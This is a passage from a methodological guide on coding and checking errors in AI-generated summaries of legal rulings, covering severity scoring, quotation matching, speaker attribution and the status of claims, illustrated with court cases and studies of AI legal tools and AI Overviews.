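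| 4 | Yes, with serious consequences that are hard to reverse | The summary drops a filing deadline and the client loses the right to sue |

A rater who is unsure between two scores should write down what the reader would do after reading the faulty summary and what they would do after reading a corrected one. If the two descriptions are the same, the score is 1 or 2, even if the faulty summary would mislead the reader.

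The claim that the court ruled on what the Authority knew would score 3 for the passenger's lawyer, who might cite the ruling as proof of knowledge. The misattributed warning about bankruptcy would also score 3 if it discouraged the lawyer from relying on the ruling. It would score 2 for a commuter who only wants to know whether to avoid the platform, because the commuter would ignore it. Scores from studies with different readers are therefore not comparable.

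The elm quarantine shows why the researcher should score severity separately from error type. The reporter thought the missing words were trivial, and they were for most readers of a San Jose newspaper. But a nursery owner who relied on the story could have broken the law by driving a truckload of elms out of the area.

An average severity score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two systems each make 29 errors in 400 claims:

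| Severity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Errors scored 3 or 4, per 100 claims | 2.3 | 0 |

The averages are identical, but only System A would lead the reader to act differently. Researchers should publish the number of errors at each level and use the rate of errors scored 3 or 4 as the main figure.

Scores on this scale cannot be converted to either of the older measures. Some errors that score 2 would meet the broadcasters' test, because a person can be materially misled about a ruling without acting on it. To compare results with the older measures, a researcher can also have raters answer the "materially mislead" question and rate a sample of the errors from 1 to 7.

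### Coding no more than the evidence shows

A codebook describes what is wrong with a text but can't show who or what wrote it. People who collect AI errors sometimes assume that an AI did.

In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court struck a brief in a divorce appeal, *Prososki v. Regan*, because it contained nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations. The opinion opens by noting that the opposing party "asserts" that generative AI produced them. The lawyer who filed the brief denied using AI, according to Legal AI Governance's online tracker entry, *Prososki v. Regan*. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) quotes the court's phrase "potentially AI-generated" in its text, but the headline omits "potentially", which is a wrong status under the codebook.

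Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of AI failures, reportedly made a similar mistake with *State v. Smith*, which the same court decided on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but said that she had not used generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents and named generative AI as the system involved, although its own rules exclude rulings that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

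The Axis entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately, so the error was in the classification. One of the tracker's checks requires an exact quotation from the ruling, but an exact quotation may not support the category assigned to it. Newsroom America could not establish whether a model, a software rule or a human editor had made the entry. Its article is a second-hand account of a ruling, so anyone using *State v. Smith* as an example should first read pages 913 and 914 of the opinion, which the article cites.

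Other databases show the uncertainty more explicitly. Charlotin warns that the list includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and often enters "implied" instead of a product name. One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has both "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its title. It concerns a faulty brief filed by two lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell. According to the entry, the judge fined the lawyers and attributed the faulty citations to either improper use of AI or gross carelessness.

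Such qualifications can disappear when one database draws on another. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that its tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. If a report has dropped the word "allegedly" from its source, the models may be unable to detect the omission.

Even the main legal research services differ in how much they assume about fake citations. UNC Law Library reports that, as of June 2026, Westlaw's notice on rulings that discuss fake citations described the citations as "likely generated by AI tools". The notice Lexis was introducing warned only that the citations "may be invalid".

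Researchers who collect published summaries, instead of generating their own with a known model, need a separate column for the evidence of authorship, with values such as "admitted", "found by a court", "asserted by someone else" and "unknown". Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that a lawyer in a New Mexico case filed a brief with testimony from invented witnesses and said he had prepared it with ChatGPT's help. That case would be "admitted". *Prososki* would be "asserted by someone else", with a note of the denial. Based on Newsroom America's account, *State v. Smith* would be "unknown", because a lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part.

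Raters should also avoid choosing a code based on what they think caused the error. For example, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as saying "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". The journalist who checked the answer noticed that several news outlets had said Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, and thought ChatGPT had probably got the phrase from them. Raters should code this error as altered quotation whether the model invented the wording or copied a reporter's paraphrase.

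## Checking quotations

Quotations are the easiest claims to check because a rater can search the source for the exact words, but people still skip this step. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reprints an explanation from lawyers who had used AI to draft a memorandum in a maritime case. They confirmed through a legal database that the cases it cited were real and relevant. The memorandum then went through more than eleven rounds of revision in about a week, but nobody compared the quotations with the opinions, and some were fictitious.

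### The steps and their limits

The check has six steps. Software can do most of the work in the first four, but a person has to do or at least review the last two.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find every quotation | Words in quotation marks or indented blocks | Words copied without quotation marks |
| 2. Normalize punctuation and ellipses | Differences in typography that would hide a true match | A changed comma that alters the meaning |
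| 3. Search for an exact match | Any quotation with a changed or invented word | Exact words with the wrong speaker or a misleading cut |
| 4. Search for a near match | The original sentence behind an altered quotation | Translations and heavy rewording |
| 5. Identify the speaker | Exact words credited to the wrong person or body | A misleading cut from the right speaker's words |
| 6. Read the surrounding passage | Words that mean something else in the document | Qualifications many pages away |

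First, the rater excludes quotation marks around titles and ironic words. Unmarked quotations are harder to spot. When Perplexity explained why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, NPR's journalists noted that it had not used quotation marks to separate direct quotations from paraphrases. Software can find such passages by listing every run of, say, eight or more words that a summary shares with the ruling. The researcher records these passages separately because their wording is accurate.

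Normalizing gives both texts the same typography by straightening curly quotation marks, rejoining words split by line breaks, and removing page headers and footnote numbers. Scanned rulings may also need correcting. Text extracted from the government's PDF of *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a US Supreme Court libel case about quotations, contains "Geriz v. Roberi Welch" once in place of "Gertz v. Robert Welch", so a summary that quoted the line correctly would fail to match.

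The rater should keep the original punctuation as well. "Officers may fine passengers who lack tickets" applies only to passengers without tickets, but with a comma after "passengers" it applies to all of them. If the software ignores commas, only a person who looks at the original will notice the change.

When a quotation contains an ellipsis, the software splits it there and searches for each part. The parts should appear in the same order and in the same passage. If one comes from page 3 and the other from page 40, the summary has joined two statements that the court made separately.

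Short fragments need checking too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a lawyer had quoted the words "may exist" from an earlier ruling that contained neither those words nor the premise he cited it for. Two words this common could appear in a long ruling by chance, so a match proves little, and the rater has to compare the sentences around them.

For near matches, software can calculate how similar two passages are:

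similarity = 1 − (word changes ÷ words in the longer version)

Perplexity, answering a BBC question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". The BBC article it cited has "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Turning one version into the other means replacing, adding or removing six words, and the longer version has 11, so the similarity is 1 − 6/11, or 45%. Software that reported only passages with a similarity above 80% would find nothing, and a rater might then record an altered quotation as an invented one, although a search for "£8,000" would have found the sentence.

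To identify the speaker, the rater reads back from the matched words to the nearest reporting verb, such as "argues", and checks whose opinion the passage is in. The rater then reads forward until the court accepts or rejects the statement, which may happen several pages later.

### What the broadcasters found

The journalists in the EBU study found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the answers that contained quotations, from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. They checked whether the quoted words matched the cited source and whether the assistant had named the right speaker, which corresponds roughly to steps 3 to 5. They rated context separately, for the whole answer, so the 12% may leave out exact quotations that were misleading because of the surrounding text.

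All three kinds of error occurred. In an answer to Germany's ZDF, Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the phrase does not appear in the cited source and seems to be fabricated. Perplexity altered Graham's words in the Birmingham answer. In an answer to Lithuania's LRT, ChatGPT quoted Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the US "balanced and fair", but the cited article correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister.

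A quotation missing from the cited source may still be real, since the assistant may have taken it from somewhere else. The Birmingham answer had two more quotations, one attributed to the union and one to the city council, that were not in the articles it cited. The BBC's team looked further and could not find them anywhere. In a study of summaries, the rater can skip this extra search, because a quotation that is not in the stored ruling is an unsupported claim wherever it came from.

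Suppose a researcher checks 163 quotations, the sample size calculated earlier. Software finds exact matches for 145, near matches for 12 and nothing for 6. Three of the near matches differ only because of scanning errors in the stored file, which leaves 9 altered quotations. The 6 without a match are unsupported claims. A rater then reads the passages behind the 145 exact matches and finds 5 quotations attributed to the wrong speaker and 3 that mean something else in context. The total is 23 errors, or 14.1% of the quotations. A researcher who stopped after the software searches would have missed 8 of them.

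### Hard cases in legal text

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over the advancement of legal fees, one side filed a brief with AI-generated errors. Lori Will, a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, ordered the lawyer who signed the brief and his firm to show why she should not sanction them (Will, 2026). Her eight-page letter opinion of 1 July 2026 contains most of the difficulties that raters will encounter.

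**Quotations inside quotations.** Will writes that a fictitious citation is not "existing law", a phrase from the court's Rule 11. A footnote in her letter quotes a similar sentence from *Mata v. Avianca*: "[a] fake opinion is not 'existing law'". If a summary credited Will with writing that a fake opinion is not existing law, a search would find the words in her letter, but a federal court in New York wrote the sentence. The rater codes this as a wrong speaker, with low severity because Will cites the sentence with approval.

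The document being summarized may contain a misquotation. In the *Fivehouse* brief, the lawyer quoted "may exist" from the earlier ruling, which doesn't contain those words. A summary would be faithful to the brief if it reported that the lawyer quoted them from the ruling, but it would attribute the lawyer's words to a court if it stated as fact that they were in the ruling.

**Bracketed changes.** Brackets show that the writer has replaced or added something. Will's letter quotes another court on a lawyer's "complete and utter disregard for [his] professional duty of candor". The software should allow any word, or none, in place of "[his]" and match the rest. The rater then checks what the original had there, because a properly marked change can still mislead. If a summary of *Harrow* quoted the majority as writing that "the Authority [had] notice", the brackets would be in the right place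 but hide the loss of "may", and the rater would code this as a wrong status.

US lawyers sometimes add "(cleaned up)" after a quotation to show that they have removed internal quotation marks, brackets, ellipses or citations to make it easier to read. The lawyer Jack Metzler proposed the convention in 2017. The *Mata* sentence would become "A fake opinion is not existing law" (cleaned up). This will match the source once the software has normalized the punctuation, but readers can no longer see that "existing law" is quoted from a rule. The rater would still code a change of wording, such as "fake case" instead of "fake opinion", as an altered quotation.

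Raters should compare quotations in the original language, because translation can make identical wording look different. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment. The EBU's report translates the quoted phrase "coucou nazi" as "Nazi hello" on one page and "Nazi salute" on the next. A rater who compared the English versions would see a misquotation in that phrase, although the French is identical. Gemini did alter other parts of the French quotation, changing the tense and adding "non, non" at the end.

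If a summary is in a different language from the ruling, software can't find an exact match for a quotation unless the court has published an official translation. Without one, a bilingual rater judges whether the translated quotation means the same as the original, and doesn't count reasonable differences in translation as errors.

A summary can present a statement as the court's own view when the court quoted it in order to reject it. Will reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". A summary could quote the second phrase exactly but attribute it to the court, although Will found that the brief misrepresented its authorities. Courts can make this mistake too. Above the Law's *Court's Latest Order In Elon Musk Case Includes Pretty Glaring Hallucination* (2025) describes an order that cited an earlier case, *Jones*,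 for the phrase "substantial compliance". A litigant pointed out that the sentence in *Jones* began with "Defendants contend" and that the court gave its own ruling later in the opinion. Above the Law suspected AI but acknowledged that a person could have made the error.

### When altered wording counts as an error

In *Masson*, the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued for libel over six passages that Janet Malcolm had put in quotation marks in a *New Yorker* article about him. None of them matched the more than 40 hours of taped interviews. As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm knew the passages were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words does not show this unless it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". It then compared each passage with the tapes.

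| Published quotation | Closest statement on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| Freud's house would have been a place of "sex, women, fun" | Its library was "priceless"; at another point, he looked forward to "great parties" there | Yes, though the Court found this one closer |
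| He took a middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| "I don't know why I put it in", about a remark in a lecture | He put it in because he believed it was true | Yes |
| He would be called "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | Nothing with this substance or tone | Yes |
| He was "the wrong man" to ask to do "the honorable thing" by staying silent | He was also told that he would "save face" and might get his job back | Yes |

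The Court did not find that Malcolm had made anything up. She maintained that some conversations were not taped and that she had taken notes of them. The case then went to trial twice. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find enough recklessness for libel.

Under a strict verbatim rule, all six passages are errors. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, argued for a rule close to this one in a partial dissent. In his view, an author who puts words in quotation marks, knowing that the speaker didn't use them, has published a known falsehood. Whether the falsehood harmed the speaker is a separate question. He complained that under the majority's test "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much".

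The majority thought a strict rule would be unworkable for journalism, because reporters reconstruct speech from notes, add punctuation and tidy up rambling sentences. The Court's own opinion does some tidying too. It first transcribes one of Masson's taped answers as "That it was, was true", then later quotes it as "[because] it was true". The brackets mark one change, but nothing marks the removal of the repeated "was". A strict rule would count that as an error, although no reader is worse off.

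Most of these difficulties don't arise with a written ruling, because the text is fixed and already punctuated, and a model that has it can copy the words exactly. White said reporters who were unsure of the wording could leave out the quotation marks, and models can do the same. Small changes also matter more in legal documents than in most interviews. For example, changing "may" to "must" in a statute turns a power into a duty.

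The material-change test is also harder to apply consistently. In *Masson*, the appeals court thought that "intellectual gigolo" left the substance of Masson's self-description unchanged, but the Supreme Court thought a jury could find a material difference. Raters will disagree too, since even judges with the same transcript did.

The codebook therefore uses the strict rule to decide whether an error occurred, with exceptions for typography and an initial capital. Raters then apply the Court's test separately and record whether the change is material. Suppose 4 of the 9 altered quotations in the sample of 163 change the meaning materially. The error rate is 14.1% (23 of 163) if every alteration counts and 11.0% (18 of 163) if only the material ones do. Publishing both rates lets readers see how much of the higher one comes from harmless rewording.

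Neither rate depends on whether anyone would win a libel case. In *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), which the Court discussed in *Masson*, a magazine quoted a federal commission's account of police brutality but left out the commission's warning that these were allegations from a civil complaint. The magazine won because libel law required proof of the publisher's state of mind, and the commission's own attitude to the allegations was unclear. A rater would still code the omission as a wrong status.

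### Right words, wrong meaning

The majority in *Masson* also observed that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning". *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), by the communication researcher Matthew McGlone, examines this practice and its effects under the name "contextomy". As The Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* points out, every quotation leaves out some context, so the omission is a contextomy only if it changes the quotation's meaning. Shorter quotations depend more on the surrounding words for their meaning.

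Ben Bradlee, the editor of *The Washington Post*, was quoted as saying "To hell with the news, I'm no longer interested in news". The Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* gives the fuller version, in which he described this attitude without adopting it and warned of the danger in saying such a thing. The encyclopedia article *Out of context* gives a medical example, in which advocates of homeopathy quoted a paper as finding "some evidence" that the treatments worked better than a placebo, leaving out the next words, "the strength of this evidence is low".

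To find such cases, the rater asks whether a reader of the full passage would draw the same conclusion about what the speaker believes. The reader would not do so for Bradlee, the homeopathy paper or the *Harrow* summary. Crediting the warning to the dissenting judge fixes the *Harrow* summary, because the judge did believe it.

A quotation can mislead even when it is attributed to the right speaker. Suppose the dissent had instead written, "If later courts extend it to hazards that nobody reported, this ruling will bankrupt every transit system." A summary that quoted only the last seven words would name the right judge and quote accurately, but it would present a conditional warning as an unconditional prediction.

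Will's letter is easy to quote misleadingly in a similar way. Writing about a lawyer who had not verified AI output, she says that using generative AI to prepare court filings is "not inherently problematic", provided that the lawyer carefully verifies the output. A summary that quoted those three words without the condition would make her sound much more relaxed about AI than she is.

A marked cut can be just as misleading as an unmarked one. Malcolm's "wrong man" passage left out the promises that Masson could save face and perhaps return to his job, without showing that anything was missing. An ellipsis would have made the cut visible, but readers would still have thought that he was only refusing to do the honorable thing, when he was also turning down a possible reward.

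Raters who already know what a summary claims may read the passage as supporting it. For disputed quotations, the researcher can prevent this by giving one rater only the sentence from the summary and another only the full passage. Each finishes the sentence "The speaker believes that…", and a third rater compares the answers. This takes three people per quotation, which is too much work for a whole sample. The result also depends on how much of the document the second rater is given. In *Jones*, the paragraph containing the phrase would have shown whose argument it was, but not how the court ruled on it.

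### Taking away the quotation marks

The defendants in *Leiske* pointed out the fabricated quotations on 27 January 2026. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. Will found that the correction "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". For example, the new version still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". *Perconti* does not contain that principle and is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit.

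Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Will later ordered the lawyer, who had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. She spared the firm sanctions because of its AI policy and training.

A rater would still mark the *Perconti* claim as unsupported after the correction, because with or without quotation marks, it isn't an altered version of any sentence in the case. But a study that checked only quotations would record an improvement. Suppose a brief has 40 quotations, 8 of them invented, and its author removes the quotation marks from those 8. The error rate for quotations falls from 20% (8 of 40) to zero (0 of 32), but the brief still contains 8 false claims about the law.

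The same effect could make one AI system look more accurate than another. Copilot had the lowest rate of quotation problems in the broadcasters' study and also quoted least often, but that rate can't show whether its paraphrases were any better. Researchers comparing two versions of a text, or two systems, should therefore calculate a single rate of wrong claims across quotations and paraphrases. If a claim loses its quotation marks between versions, the rater still checks it against the source document, as a paraphrase.

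## Checking paraphrased claims for speaker, status and conditions

The *Perconti* claim was false with or without quotation marks, and no search for its exact words could have shown that. Most of a summary is paraphrase, which a rater can check only by reading. The check has seven steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Replace pronouns and vague references with whatever they refer to in the summary.
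3. Find the passage in the source document that bears on the claim.
4. Ask who is speaking in that passage.
5. Ask what force the statement has.
6. Ask under what conditions it applies.
7. Ask as of what date it holds.

### Splitting without losing context

Small claims are easy to check, and a rater can say exactly which one is wrong. But splitting can remove the words that make a claim true. Suppose a summary contains this sentence, based on the liability rule added to the *Harrow* ruling earlier: "An authority with notice of a hazard is liable only if it had time to make repairs, and one judge dissented." The sentence is faithful and makes two claims, one about liability and one about the dissent. A rater who kept splitting might end up with three:

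- An authority with notice of a hazard is liable.
- The authority had time to make repairs.
- One judge dissented.

The claim about liability has lost its condition, and nothing in the ruling supports the claim about repairs. The error rate for this sentence has risen from 0 of 2 to 2 of 3, and the rater caused both errors.

Splitting text into very small claims works better for other kinds of text. In *FActScore*, published in 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues divided biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", such as a person's birthplace, and checked each against Wikipedia. Legal rules often can't be checked apart from their qualifications, so raters of legal summaries should keep words such as "if", "unless", "only" and "alleged" attached to whatever they limit, even if the resulting claim is long.

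Researchers call the second step decontextualization, which Eunsol Choi and colleagues defined in *Decontextualization* (2021). The rewritten sentence has to make sense alone and keep the meaning the original had in context. For example, "It denied this" might become "The Authority denied that the platform was hazardous".

Any context added to a claim can itself be wrong. Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett therefore argue in *Molecular Facts* (2024) for adding only as much as the claim needs to be unambiguous. In *DnDScore* (2024), Miriam Wanner and colleagues point out that splitting isolates a fact while decontextualization puts other facts back in, so a checker may not know which to verify. Their method verifies the small claim and treats the rest as background. Human raters can do the same by writing the claim in one column and the restored context in another.

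Some sentences have more than one reading. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft introduced Claimify, a system that extracts a claim only when the correct reading is clear enough. That suits a fact-checking tool, but an accuracy study that skipped ambiguous sentences would leave out some of the most misleading ones. Raters should write down each reading and mark the sentence as ambiguous.

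Raters should also restore references using only the summary, not the source document. A rater who knows that the bankruptcy warning in *Harrow* came from the dissent might replace "the court warned" with "a dissenting judge warned", which would correct the summary's error before it was checked.

### Finding the passage and its speaker

To find the passage behind a paraphrase, the rater searches for details that a model is unlikely to reword, such as names, dates, sums of money and section numbers. If that fails, the rater reads the parts of the document where the topic would belong. To check a claim that something is absent, the rater has to read the whole document. When Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools for *Hallucination-Free?*, Westlaw's tool stated that a 1916 Supreme Court decision did not mention an earlier case about a ship called the *Hesper*, although the Court had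 expressly relied on that case.

The first relevant passage in an opinion may not state the court's final position. Another Westlaw answer credited the Supreme Court of Alaska with the view that patients can't recover for the emotional harm of a misdiagnosis unless they were physically injured. The trial court had taken that view, and the Supreme Court reversed it. A third answer correctly stated the holding of a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, but attributed it to the larger group of the court's judges who overruled the panel. Raters therefore need to record which court, and which of its judges, held each view.

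In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a widely used standard, "attributable to identified sources", for deciding whether a source supports a claim. The rater first decides whether the claim is understandable in its context. If it is, the rater asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. The rater doesn't judge whether the claim is true, so the standard measures faithfulness to the source.

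For the *Harrow* summary, the test sentence would be "According to the ruling, the decision will bankrupt every transit system." A rater could reasonably agree, because those words appear in the published ruling, although they are from the dissent. The test can also miss when a summary omits a claim's status. "According to the complaint, the platform was hazardous" is correct, so the claim "the platform was hazardous" passes even if the summary never mentions that Harrow only alleged it. In both cases, the test sentence includes an attribution that readers of the summary never see.

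A stricter version of this check names the speaker instead of the document and keeps the summary's verb. "According to the majority, the decision will bankrupt every transit system" is plainly wrong. So is "the court found that the platform was hazardous", because the court made no such finding.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

Magesh and colleagues also needed a category for answers that cite a real case for something it doesn't support. They compiled 202 questions, copying 40 from an existing legal benchmark and bar exam practice material and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. The set had 80 questions on general legal research, 70 on matters that depend on the place or date, 22 with mistaken premises and 30 on simple facts about cases. Between March and May 2024,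 the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, GPT-4 without access to a legal database.

Raters judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. An answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that it misinterpreted or that did not apply. For instance, an answer that correctly said US law protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would be misgrounded. An answer counted as "hallucinated" if it was incorrect or misgrounded. It counted as "incomplete" if the tool refused to answer, missed the question or gave no citations for its main points.

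The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI is less reliable than Lexis+ AI if we exclude the many questions it did not properly answer, though it looks equally reliable if we include them. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

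Length explains part of Westlaw's higher rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If every word carried the same risk of an error, lengthening the Lexis answers to 350 words would raise their rate from 17% to about 26% (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). That increase is roughly half of the gap between the two products.

These rates combine wrong law with wrong citations, so they aren't rates of misattribution. The researchers judged citations only in correct answers, and an answer that credited a litigant's argument to the court would usually have counted as incorrect. The labels seem fairly reliable. A fourth rater who had only the written instructions agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of the 48 answers they relabelled.

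A working link can hide this kind of error. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case but implied that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, when Judge Brinkema had.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the 2024 study predates both Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Thomson Reuters disputed the results, citing lower rates in its internal testing. The benchmarking company Vals AI published a newer test of legal research tools in October 2025, but it covered ChatGPT, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, not the two market leaders. No independent group appears to have repeated the 2024 study on their current products.

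The error still occurs. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit criticized a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel that cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't show how often this happens.

### People and companies in the wrong role

A summary can describe a crime or a lawsuit accurately and still misstate someone's role in it. Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials in Germany. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft's Copilot reportedly presented him as the offender in cases he had covered, including cases of child abuse and fraud, and gave out his contact details.

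German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's name may be the only full one on the page. That could explain the error, but this is a guess. Rulings carry the same risk because they name judges, lawyers and witnesses alongside the parties.

Microsoft removed the false statements, but they reportedly came back. The broadcaster SWR reported in 2024 that prosecutors had declined to pursue Bernklau's complaint because they could not identify a person as the author. His case does not appear to have led to a court ruling.

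In another German case, a court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims from an AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. DW reports that Google had argued that users could check the linked sources, but the judges rejected this and called the overview "a self-contained statement". Google said it would appeal. Raters should also judge a summary as a self-contained statement and count a false claim as an error even if it links to the correct source.

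Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), an AI Overview told searchers that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The state had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The complaint also quotes a second overview, which closely resembles a press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison sues solar lenders over $35M in deceptive hidden fees* (2024). The table compares the second overview with the press release.

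| AI Overview | Press release |
|---|---|
| The office sued "solar lending companies" | It sued GoodLeap, Sunlight Financial, Solar Mosaic and Dividend Solar Finance |
| "including Wolf River Electric" | Wolf River does not appear |
| "over hidden fees and other practices" | The suit concerned $35 million in hidden fees |
| The office obtained judgments "returning over $300,000 to consumers" | An earlier suit against other companies won $310,000 for consumers |

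The overview about sales practices was mostly right, but it attributed other companies' alleged acts to Wolf River, which the codebook classifies as a wrong speaker. A check of status alone would have missed the error, because the overview described the accusations as "allegations". To catch it, the rater lists from the source who sued, who was sued and who decided, then compares those names with the ones in the summary.

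The complaint describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the overview, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it", but a version of the claim still appeared in a search on 11 November 2025.

Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota court in January 2026 because Google had requested the move too late. Google had 30 days to do so after receiving a letter in March 2025 that put the damages at $24.7 million. The decision concerned only that deadline, not whether Google had defamed anyone, and no ruling on the defamation claim appears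 to have followed.

In a newer suit with a similar complaint, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews presented him as a murderer serving a life sentence, in one instance "according to Wikipedia". According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, but his claims remain unproven.

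### Testing the status of a statement

To check a claim's status, the rater writes down the strongest verb the passage supports, such as "alleged", "argued", "assumed", "found", "proposed" or "ordered", and compares it with the summary's verb.

The suits that Sergii Grybniak brought against Google and X concern an allegation reported as a finding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of selling crypto tokens without registering them and of misleading investors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) sets out what happened to each accusation:

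| Matter | What the court did | Strongest accurate verb |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered sale of tokens | Ruled for the SEC without a trial | Found |
| Misleading investors | Declined to rule for the SEC, because the facts were in dispute | Alleged |
| Final orders, including a $100,000 penalty | Entered a judgment that Grybniak accepted without admitting or denying the allegations | Ordered |

X's chatbot Grok reportedly answered that Grybniak had committed securities fraud "according to" the SEC and a federal court ruling. The rater should split this sentence into two claims, one about the SEC and one about the court. Law professor Eugene Volokh thought the SEC claim seemed true and the court claim seemed incorrect.

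The SEC's notice of the final judgment, *Sergii "Sergey" Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc* (2025), refers in its headline to an "Unregistered and Misleading ICO" (initial coin offering), and a reader could easily take "misleading" as the court's finding. The judgment also imposed injunctions under parts of the law's antifraud section, which Grybniak argues require only negligence, not an intent to deceive. A summary could therefore accurately say that a court barred him from violating antifraud provisions, but not that it found he committed fraud. His description of the judgment is also a litigant's argument, so a summary of his complaint should attribute it to him.

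Lawyers and officials can also treat a proposed rule as law. In *LeCroy Research Systems v. Commissioner*, a 1984 tax case, the Second Circuit rejected the idea that proposed regulations had changed the official guidance a company had relied on. The court wrote that proposed regulations "are suggestions made for comment; they modify nothing."

The status of a US federal rule is usually easy to classify. In the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, a proposed rule is labeled as one and normally has a deadline for comments, while a final rule has an effective date. A summary of a proposed rule should say that it "would require" something, because "requires" implies that the requirement already exists. Many summaries could be corrected by adding "would".

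### Testing conditions and dates

Conditions are harder to find than status words because they may be far from the statement they limit. A statute can define "vehicle" in its opening section and regulate vehicles forty pages later. The rater looks for words such as "if", "unless", "except" and "only", and checks the definitions and scope sections.

If a rater can find a situation that the summary's claim covers but the source's statement does not, the summary has lost a condition. For example, "An authority with notice of a hazard is liable" covers an authority that learned of the hazard one minute before the accident, but the *Harrow* rule doesn't, because that authority had no time to make repairs.

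PPC Land's account of Wolf River's complaint extended an allegation about two sources to others. The company alleged that two of the sources Google cited, the Attorney General's 2022 announcement and a local news article, never mentioned it. PPC Land listed those two along with a newspaper article and customer reviews, and wrote that none of them mentioned Wolf River. But according to the complaint, one source was a Better Business Bureau review of Wolf River. The complaint's allegation about the reviews was only that they did not mention a state lawsuit.

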